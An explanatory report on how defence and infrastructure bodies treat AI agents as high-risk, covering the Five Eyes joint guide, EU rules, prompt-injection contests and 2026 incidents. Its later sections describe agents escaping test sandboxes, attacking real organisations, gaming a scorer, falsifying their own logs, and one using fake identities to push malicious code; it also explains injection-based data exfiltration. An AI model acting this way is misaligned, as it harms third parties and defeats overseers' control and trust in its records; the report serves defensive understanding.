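# Treating autonomous AI agents as high-risk components in defence and critical infrastructure

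## What AI agents are and who issues the guidance

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human intervention. A chatbot can draft an email for a person to send, while an agent can send it and, with the right connections, pay an invoice, change a firewall setting or restart a server. Government agencies that protect computer networks have begun to worry about this because agents are increasingly used in defence organisations and critical infrastructure, which includes the power, water, transport and other systems a country depends on.

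In spring 2026 six of these agencies, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, set out their advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (the joint guide). They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad or unrestricted access, and to plan for unexpected behaviour. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise containment and the ability to undo actions over efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a job needs an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it.

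### The parts of an agent

The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. By itself it can only take in and produce text, so it cannot open a file or log in to anything. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. Tools are ordinary programs and connections, such as a web search, a command line or a link to the payments system. Memory is a store of notes and earlier results that the harness gives back to the model so that a long job does not start afresh at every step. Credentials are the secret keys or digital tokens the agent uses to prove its identity to other computers. Those computers attach privileges to that identity, which are rights to read, change or run something.

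According to the joint guide, an agent's design also includes goals and triggers. A goal can be as loose as "minimise downtime for this server", which leaves the model to work out the steps. A trigger is a condition that starts the agent, so it can run without a person starting it. Some agents create sub-agents for parts of a job, and a system with many agents needs a coordinator. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on technology, describes an "orchestration layer" that delegates tasks, assigns roles and retrieves memory. Microsoft's MDASH, a system for finding weaknesses in software, coordinates more than 100 specialised agents. An organisation that thinks it has bought one agent may therefore have bought many, each of which needs some kind of access.

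In an update on harnesses, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, argues that a well-engineered harness can matter as much as the model inside it. It says that mid-tier models in a good harness can match the results of the most advanced models. The directorate bases this on tests of cyber security skill such as CyberGym, so the finding may not carry over in full to an agent that schedules maintenance or answers customers. Even so, a buyer can't rely on a safety test of the model alone to show what the finished agent can do, and may need a fresh assessment when an old model is put in a new harness.

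### From an instruction to an effect

One scenario in the agencies' joint guide illustrates the mechanism. A company sets up an agent to install security patches on its devices and gives it broad write access to their file systems. An employee then asks it to apply the latest patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs.

The harness first assembles a block of text for the model, containing the agent's standing instructions, the employee's request, any relevant notes from memory and a description of each available tool. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, such as running the installer with a particular patch on a particular machine. The harness checks the call against any limits the designers built in and, if none applies, runs the tool with the agent's credentials. The device then checks whether those credentials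 give the account permission to write there. They do, so the installer changes the files. This is the first point at which the agent uses a privilege and anything on the device changes. The harness adds the tool's result to the text, and the model picks the next action.

The next action deletes the firewall logs, which record the traffic the firewall allowed or blocked. It takes the same route and passes the same check, because permission to write to the file system also covers deleting parts of it. In the agencies' scenario, the employee is a malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group who is covering their tracks. The device can't detect this because it checks only the agent's identity.

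A wiser model might have refused. The company could also have prevented the deletion in two ways that do not depend on the model's judgement. The harness could have held the call until a person approved it, or the agent's account could have had no permission to alter or delete logs. Much of the later argument about agents concerns these two controls and how far to rely on the model instead.

An AI agent can cause unwanted effects without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. The stakes were tiny, but the customer who lost the place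 had no dealings with the agent.

Such effects are harder to catch when agents act quickly. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in a post that New Business republished, says agents may act faster than people can meaningfully review their actions.

### Terms from computer security

Most of the terms in the guidance are older than AI agents. Least privilege, for example, is the rule that a person or program holds only the rights its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. A calendar assistant needs to see the meetings of the person who asks it a question. If it can read everybody's meetings, it breaks the rule, even if it never misuses the extra access. The agencies warn in the joint guide that organisations often grant too much access at the design stage. The usual reason is that broad access is easier to set up.

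Prompt injection is a newer attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, so that the model follows them. For example, an agent that monitors a mailbox might open a phishing email whose text tells it to download malware. The attacker doesn't need a password, only a way to get text to the model. The attack works because language models receive the owner's instructions and a stranger's text in the same form and cannot reliably tell them apart. The Australian directorate says the problem cannot be fixed, as iTnews reported in *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*.

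A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The agencies' example is a purchasing agent with wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted account did everything. Prompt injection is one common way to confuse a deputy, but a plain request can also do it, as with the insider and the firewall logs. In both cases the damage depends on what the agent's account is allowed to do, which is why the agencies return to privileges so often.

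The blast radius is everything that could be harmed if one component fails or is taken over. Suppose a customer-support agent shares a poorly divided network with the agents that handle billing and refunds. An attacker who gets into the support agent can then reach the other two, so the blast radius includes the company's money as well as its support tickets.

Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and breakers. For example, a controller might open a valve when the pressure in a pipe rises too high. A company can restore a deleted office file from a backup, but a backup can't reverse the physical effects of opening a valve. The joint guide mainly covers agents in ordinary IT environments, so it gives an engineer at a water company general rules but less guidance on the plant itself. For AI governance in OT, it refers readers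 to a separate set of principles from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

### Who wrote the joint guide, and for whom

Six agencies wrote the guidance: the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre; CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States; the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security; and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their five countries make up the Five Eyes, a long-standing intelligence partnership. Australia holds the copyright, and the American announcements name the Australian agency first among the partners.

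The two American agencies that helped write the guide are CISA and the NSA. CISA is the civilian agency that helps operators of critical infrastructure defend their networks. The NSA is part of the Department of War, and its security work covers the government's national security systems and the companies that supply the armed forces. The guide therefore has both a civilian and a military sponsor, though neither agency wrote a separate version for its own audience.

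Four agencies announced the same publication, but the dates they give differ by a day. The NSA (2026) dates its release 30 April 2026, while CISA (2026) sent its notice at 9 a.m. Eastern time on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate's announcement (2026) and New Zealand's page for the guide, NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), are also dated 1 May. Time zones may explain part of the difference, since an afternoon in Maryland is already the next morning in Canberra.

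The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued its own web edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), later, on 21 July. Its wording differs slightly, recommending that agents be adopted "cautiously" where the Australian text has "with security in mind". The limits on access and on sensitive tasks are the same in both.

The agencies' guidance covers agents built on large language models and is meant for government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. Within those groups, the agencies distinguish between developers, who build agents, vendors, who sell them, and operators, who run them. They specify which readers each part of the practical advice concerns most. For example, the advice on giving every agent its own identity is mainly for developers, while the advice on monitoring an agent at work is for vendors and operators. The agencies group the risks into five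 categories and want organisations to manage them within existing cyber security arrangements instead of setting up a separate discipline for AI.

None of this guidance is law. The joint guide closes with a disclaimer that its material is general and no substitute for legal advice, and the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it. The NSA "encouraged" users of agents, including those in the defence sector, to adopt the measures. CISA told organisations to implement them, but attached no deadline or penalty. A company that ignores the guide breaks no rule unless a statute, a regulator or a contract separately imposes the same duty. In November, CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Australia, one of the five countries behind the guide, intended to go further.

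### The documents that followed

The national agencies kept publishing through 2026, partly because incidents kept occurring. The main documents on agents, with one on OT, came in this order:

- **15 May:** The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a blog post, "Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI". The news aggregator Cyber Tzar records the date, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* describes the post as a summary of the joint guide.
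- **13 July:** The Australian Signals Directorate issued its update on harnesses, which Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates.
- **24 July:** The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) restated its advice on agents after OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- **28 July:** Australia released advice on isolating vital OT from other networks, which appears in the Australian Signals Directorate's *All news*.
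- **11 August:** The directorate published its notice on the gym-booking assistant.
- **20 August:** The UK centre published interim practical advice for organisations that build or run agents. It intends to replace this with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The accountancy body ICAEW notes that the post is for system designers and operators in organisations of every size, as well as the public sector.
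- **12 November:** Australia published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, which complements the joint guide and leaves out agents in everyday production use.

The Australian directorate has also issued guidance on AI agent harnesses and an alert for Australian organisations about misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues something other than what its users or makers intended.

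## How the guidance classifies AI agents

The joint guide sorts risks into categories, but it doesn't classify agents or label products, and it has no formal class called "high-risk component". The high-risk treatment comes from four pieces of advice in different parts of the document. Organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", adopt it while "never granting it broad or unrestricted access", and assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly". They should also put "high-risk agents into distinct domains", which in practice means separate parts of a network, where a failure can't easily spread to the rest.

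The advice to keep high-risk agents in separate domains is odd given the low-risk rule, since an organisation that followed the rule would have few such agents. The agencies also recommend human approval for "high stakes actions", and they open the guide by observing that agents already "support mission-critical capabilities" in defence and critical infrastructure. They seem to expect that some readers already use agents for riskier tasks than the rule allows, or soon will.

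The agencies also do not define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive", so each organisation has to decide for itself which jobs qualify. To do that, it needs to know how agents go wrong and what makes one agent more dangerous than another. The guide describes the first at length, but readers have to piece together the second from several parts of it.

### Five categories of risk

The agencies begin with privilege risks, because an agent's privileges determine how much harm it can do. An agent can have more rights than its job needs because someone misconfigured it or because it inherited a role from another account. An attacker can also steal the keys an agent uses to identify itself, which is easier when an organisation never changes them or shares one set among several agents. The agencies illustrate this category with the purchasing agent, whose wide access lets an attacker alter contracts and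 approve payments.

Design and configuration risks come from choices people make before the agent starts work. In the agencies' example, a company sets up an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up account details. It adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier without reviewing what that component can do, and it checks permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker later takes over the component. The agent still relies on the stored permission, so the attacker can use account functions that should have required a fresh check each time. Because the network is poorly divided, the attacker can also reach the billing and refund agents, as in the earlier blast radius example.

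Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something its owner did not want, even though its permissions are set correctly. The agencies give the example of the patch installer that deletes firewall logs on request. They also warn of specification gaming, in which an agent meets its goal as written but defeats the purpose. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require a reboot. The agencies add that some AI systems have hidden their true capabilities and that agents may act differently during evaluation, which could make test results less reliable.

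The firewall scenario could equally illustrate a privilege risk, since the deletion succeeded only because the agent had broad write access. Most real failures will probably also fit several categories, so the categories are more useful as a checklist for design reviews than as a way to classify incidents.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data. The guidance's scenario starts with a small coordination flaw among agents that plan, retrieve information and carry out tasks. They keep replanning and passing vague subtasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some agents fail and produce invented results, which others accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious tool, whose output contains instructions that take over a neighbouring agent and expose sensitive documents. Testing each agent separately might reveal no fault in any of them.

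An agent's choice of tools is a separate weak point. Agents tend to prefer tools with persuasive descriptions, so a supplier or an attacker can get a tool chosen just by how they describe it. The agencies therefore want tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language.

Accountability risks concern the difficulty of explaining a result afterwards. If several agents share the work of approving payments and a wrong payment goes out, investigators struggle to find the cause because each agent made a small part of the decision and the logs are in different places. They may not be able to reproduce the error either, because an agent can act differently on two identical prompts. Recording everything is of limited help because the logs become very long and much of their content is repetitive. For a ministry or an armed force that must answer for its decisions, these difficulties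 could be reason enough not to give an agent a task, even one it rarely gets wrong.

All five scenarios are hypothetical, and the agencies don't say how often each occurs. The categories describe how an agent could fail, but a security team can't use them to work out which failure is most likely or how much to spend on preventing it.

### What makes one agent riskier than another

The agencies also say that an agent's risk can vary greatly with its permissions and the actions it can take. The variables that matter most across the guidance are access, autonomy, reversibility and exposure to untrusted input. Neither the joint guide nor the later British advice combines them into a score.

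Access covers the data an agent can read, the systems it can change and the credentials it holds. It also includes indirect access. For example, an agent with no rights in a billing system may still be able to send requests to an agent that has them.

Reversibility means whether someone can undo the result of an action. The agencies want human review particularly where actions are "difficult to reverse", and give deletion of critical records as an example. Letting a stranger read a confidential document is also irreversible, whereas a team can undo a program update in minutes by reinstalling the old version.

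Exposure to untrusted input matters because it allows prompt injection. An agent that reads only records its owner controls gives an attacker fewer ways to inject instructions than one that reads incoming email or searches the web, though a malicious colleague can still write to those records.

On autonomy, the most detailed advice comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, describes the three levels of human involvement that the centre distinguishes in its August advice:

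- **Human in the loop:** a person approves actions before they happen.
- **Human on the loop:** a person monitors the agent and can intervene.
- **Human out of the loop:** the agent works without human review.

The centre wants organisations to decide how much autonomy a job needs, and how much risk they will accept, before they choose any controls. Greater autonomy increases the potential damage from a malfunction because fewer people have a chance to stop it. The difference between having a human "in the loop" and "on the loop" depends heavily on speed. If an agent deletes a thousand records in two seconds, a supervisor watching it is only nominally on the loop and can do little except start the recovery.

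No single one of the four variables determines how risky an agent is. An agent that sorts public weather reports inside a sandbox can run overnight without review and do almost no harm. An agent with administrator rights over a whole network is dangerous even if a person approves its actions, because one careless approval may be enough to cause serious damage.

### How the EU draws the line

In the European Union, "high-risk" is a legal category based on how a system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the law's four levels of risk, from uses that the EU bans to uses that carry little or no risk. High-risk systems are legal, but the companies that provide or deploy them have extra duties. By contrast, the joint guide advises organisations not to give agents high-risk tasks.

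The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk under Article 6 of the Act. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws and need an outside assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. For critical infrastructure, Annex III includes AI systems that their makers intend as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

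These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the date for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The product rules follow on 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

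The infrastructure category is also narrower than it sounds. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing on the Commission's draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, a system falls into the category only if it is a safety component, serves one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and is operated by an organisation that the authorities have designated as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same software at a smaller, undesignated water company would fall outside the category, as would systems that only improve efficiency or serve only cyber security.

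McCann FitzGerald explain that the Act will not cover a system already in use before December 2027 unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030. If an agent's supplier replaces the model every few months, whether the agent stays exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends largely on what its provider says it is for, which is awkward for agents because companies often sell them as tools for almost anything. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A customer may also take on the legal duties of a provider, for example if a water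 company turns a general-purpose agent into a safety component. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission issued this draft in May, before the July amendments.

The European and Five Eyes approaches can classify the same software in opposite ways. The Commission counts CV-sorting software for recruitment as high-risk, even if the agent doing the sorting can only read one folder. A security agent with administrator rights across an electricity company's network might fall outside the EU's infrastructure category because it serves only cyber security, but under the joint guide it would be by far the greater risk. The EU is also protecting people's rights, such as fair treatment in hiring, which a security agency has no reason to consider when it advises on network access. Defence organisations can't rely on the Act in any case, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military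 purposes.

### Rating three agents

A water company, for example, might be considering three agents. One summarises reports and suppliers' documents for staff. Another installs security patches on office computers and servers overnight. The third adjusts pump speeds to keep the pressure steady in a district's pipes. The agencies provide no scoring method, so the ratings here are a judgement based on their rules and the four variables.

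| | Document summariser | Patch installer | Pump-control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Reads selected files | Changes software on many machines | Changes the state of physical equipment |
| Autonomy | A person reads and uses the summary | Runs overnight without review | Acts continuously without review |
| Reversibility | Easy to discard a bad summary, impossible to recall leaked data | Usually possible to remove a patch, harder to recover deleted data | Possible to reset a pump, but not to undo a burst pipe |
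| Untrusted input | High if it reads outside documents | Moderate: staff requests and suppliers' files | Low if it reads only the plant's own sensors |
| Rating under the joint guide | Low, if the files are not sensitive | High with broad access, moderate with narrow access | High |
| EU AI Act | Usually outside the high-risk category | Probably outside | Inside if it is a safety component at a designated critical entity |

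Read-only access stops the summariser from changing anything, but it could still leak data. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) explains that this can happen when an agent has access to private information, exposure to outside content and a way to make outbound connections. An attacker plants an instruction in a document, and the agent follows it by adding private data to the next web address it visits. The attacker then reads the data from the request.

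The company can block most of this by letting the summariser connect only to approved destinations, or to none. If the company also keeps confidential files out of reach, the summariser easily meets the low-risk rule. If the summariser can read personnel records and has open web access, it fails the "non-sensitive" half of the rule and may well be more dangerous than a carefully restricted patch installer.

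Patching is the hardest of the three to place. It is repetitive and well defined, two qualities the agencies look for in tasks suited to agents, but its risk depends on the design. An agent with broad write access to every machine matches the one in the firewall scenario, and a single bad instruction can affect the whole company. The company could instead limit the agent to installing approved patches on office computers, with no access to logs. That agent could still take a department offline for a morning, so "moderate" seems fair. A cautious reader of the joint guide would keep it off the servers until it had a record of working well.

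The pump agent scores well on untrusted input, but this reduces its risk very little. Even without an attacker, it can misread a faulty sensor or pursue its target in a way nobody foresaw, with physical consequences. Narrowing its privileges helps less than it does for the patch installer, because control of even one pump is enough to do damage. A version that only recommends settings for an operator to enter would carry much less risk, though the operator would still need enough time and knowledge to reject a bad recommendation.

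The pump agent's position is less clear under EU law. In the examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, an AI sensor that monitors water pressure is high-risk, while an assistant that gives recommendations and predicts energy consumption is not. An agent marketed to keep pressure within safe limits resembles the sensor. One marketed to cut the electricity bill looks more like optimisation, and the July amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, exclude systems that serve only to optimise performance. However, the amended definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu also covers a component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", so a lawyer could argue the case either way. Under the joint guide, how the maker markets the agent doesn't matter, because it moves the same water in both cases.

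### Is the low-risk rule too crude?

The three ratings suggest that risk depends on access and design at least as much as on the task. A rule that restricts all agents to low-risk tasks will therefore sometimes block a well-contained agent from useful work. The rule may also be too weak, because a manager can call almost any office task low-risk and the agencies give no definition that rules this out.

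Cyber defence fits the low-risk, non-sensitive category least well, because an agent that defends a network has to see sensitive data and be able to act on critical systems, perhaps by disconnecting a machine. Yet two of the six agencies behind the low-risk rule, Britain's NCSC and the Australian Signals Directorate, see a possible use for agents in this work. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup*, the NCSC and a government department are developing Cyber Shield, a blueprint for national-scale cyber defence with agents. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also encourages defenders to explore the idea. The Australian Signals Directorate says that agents have the potential to become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders.

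In its July statement, the Australian Signals Directorate told organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and then expand an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope as confidence and assurance grow. The joint guide recommends the same approach, which it calls progressive deployment. An organisation first restricts what the agent can do, for instance by putting it in a sandbox or connecting it to only a few functions of another system. It then grants more access and autonomy in phases, using continuous evaluation to inform each decision to expand. If the agent fails, the organisation withdraws some of that access and autonomy.

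Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running the first experiments when staff are around to watch, and allowing night and weekend operation only after the controls have proved effective. The water company could let its patch installer update ten spare laptops on a weekday morning, with a technician approving each installation. If that went well for some weeks, it could move on to the office computers, and much later to the servers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the centre also advises organisations to check regularly whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate to the risk they are willing to take.

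Gradual expansion answers the objection that the rule is permanently too strict, but it requires deciding when an agent is ready for more access. The agencies set no threshold, such as a number of months without an incident or a score on a particular test. In May, the NCSC said an agent is "not ready for deployment" if its owners can't understand, monitor or contain its actions, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. This minimum test is useful for rejecting an agent, but much less useful for deciding whether one that passes should get access to the servers.

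Better testing would help, but the agencies write in the joint guide that results from existing tests can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They say the resulting gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". An organisation could therefore wait a long time for convincing evidence or, if it is in a hurry, decide that the evidence it already has is convincing.

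A cruder rule has some merit here. A finer rating system would depend on the same weak tests, even if it looked more scientific, and a team under pressure to deliver could adjust the scores until its project passed. Reversibility is probably the safest basis for expanding an agent's access, because a company can test whether it can restore a laptop without predicting what the agent will do. The company could therefore widen the patch installer's access fairly soon, one group of machines at a time. It would have to wait much longer with the pump agent, because it can't practise recovering from a burst main.

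## What tests and incidents show about agent failures

Evidence for the joint guide's warnings comes from competitions that award prizes for tricking agents, and from a series of incidents in 2026 in which agents went far beyond their tasks without being tricked.

### Agents misled by outsiders

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules. Gray Swan AI, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses, hosted the contest. Its sponsors included the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models. The contestants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. Each agent had simulated tools and a set of rules, and an attack succeeded if the agent broke one of the rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records.

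The organisers' paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes, or roughly 3.4% of attempts. Its headline rate is higher, at 12.7%, because it counts successes per session and a session could include several attempts. Attackers succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they addressed the agent directly and in 27.1% when they hid instructions in material it would read. The rate for hidden instructions rose to 36.8% when attackers wanted the agent to take a forbidden action. This gap is a problem for organisations because they can decide who may talk to an agent but have much less control over what strangers write in the emails and web pages it reads.

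Attacks from the contest also worked on new targets. The organisers picked 4,700 of them and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. One try caused 20% to 60% of the rule violations, depending on the model, and ten tries caused nearly all of them on most models. These figures overstate what a newcomer could do, since every attack in the set had already worked at least once, but a real attacker can also copy a working attack. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to trick.

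*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which attackers could use only hidden instructions. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

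Across all models, the 2026 rate was about 3.2% per attempt, close to the 3.4% of a year earlier. Agents may still have improved, since the later contest used different scenarios and required concealment. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because contestants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. The exact percentages will date quickly, as most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra have since appeared. The seventeenfold gap between the best and worst models is more useful to a buyer, who could reasonably ask a supplier for the equivalent figure.

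Even the best of these rates gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The same calculation for other rates gives:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 63% | 99% |
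| 1% | 10% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which real attempts are not. If an attacker sends the same email 200 times, a message that failed at first will probably keep failing, so 87% is too high. The average also obscures large differences between tasks, since no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of the scenarios. But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the calculation predicts, unless the defender notices and blocks them first. In the 2026 contest, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model.

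An agent that handles an organisation's incoming mail may read thousands of outside messages a day. Most will be harmless, but an attacker can keep sending hostile ones with little effort. It is safer to assume that one will eventually work and to ask what the agent's account could do then. Dziemian and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and call for designs that keep untrusted text from steering an agent's actions, as well as better model training.

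### Agents that overstep on their own

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI had intentionally left off the safeguards that normally restrict high-risk cyber activity, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they got onto the internet, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in other software that OpenAI hosted, and then got into Hugging Face's systems.

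The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI let its investigators read more than a thousand transcripts. They found that a mistake in the benchmark had made some tasks impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents used the repository this way, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

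Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. Instead of just submitting the flags, large groups of agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, because they wrongly expected it to check how they had got them. That work led to the attack. METR concludes that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. The Australian directorate had written in July that the models were trying to get the benchmark's solution, but METR published a month later and had the agents' own messages as evidence.

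The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified entries, though all on a small scale. An organisation that plans to reconstruct an agent's mistakes from its logs therefore needs to keep those logs where the agent can't change them.

METR's investigation was limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report marks any removal important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

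OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found among 141,006 test runs. In each case the model's task was to retrieve a flag from a fictional organisation's computers. The instructions described everything as a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where to look. The internet connection was in fact open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. The filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses for released models were off, though the tested models still had their safety training.

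The three models went on to attack real organisations:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It took login details and reached a database of customer or business records in live use. It recognised that the company was real but carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
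- **An internal research model** failed to reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

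Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, because the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. To check this, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 at points in the original run and gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation.

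Mythos 5's explanations misled software as well as people. When Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, they missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning made it appear that nothing real was at stake. The filters on one of Anthropic's released models would have blocked all three of the original incidents. The open connection also mattered. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent tests inside the company's own sandbox tools found no case of a model breaking through the boundary, but did find models exploiting mistakes in how people had set the sandboxes up.

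AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools while solving security challenges in simulated networks. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

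In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the test. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test live and discovered the activity when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

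Faulty instructions explain part of the agents' behaviour. Some challenges prohibited using the network that the intended solution required, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. The agents also had no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone. Yet AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

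AISI's researchers later replayed the attack in a simulation. When a job runs long, the harness condenses the earlier work into a summary for the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers asked it separately about the same situation, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they acknowledged the harm, though the size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on how the researchers worded the question. Asking a model what it considers acceptable is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does during a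 long task.

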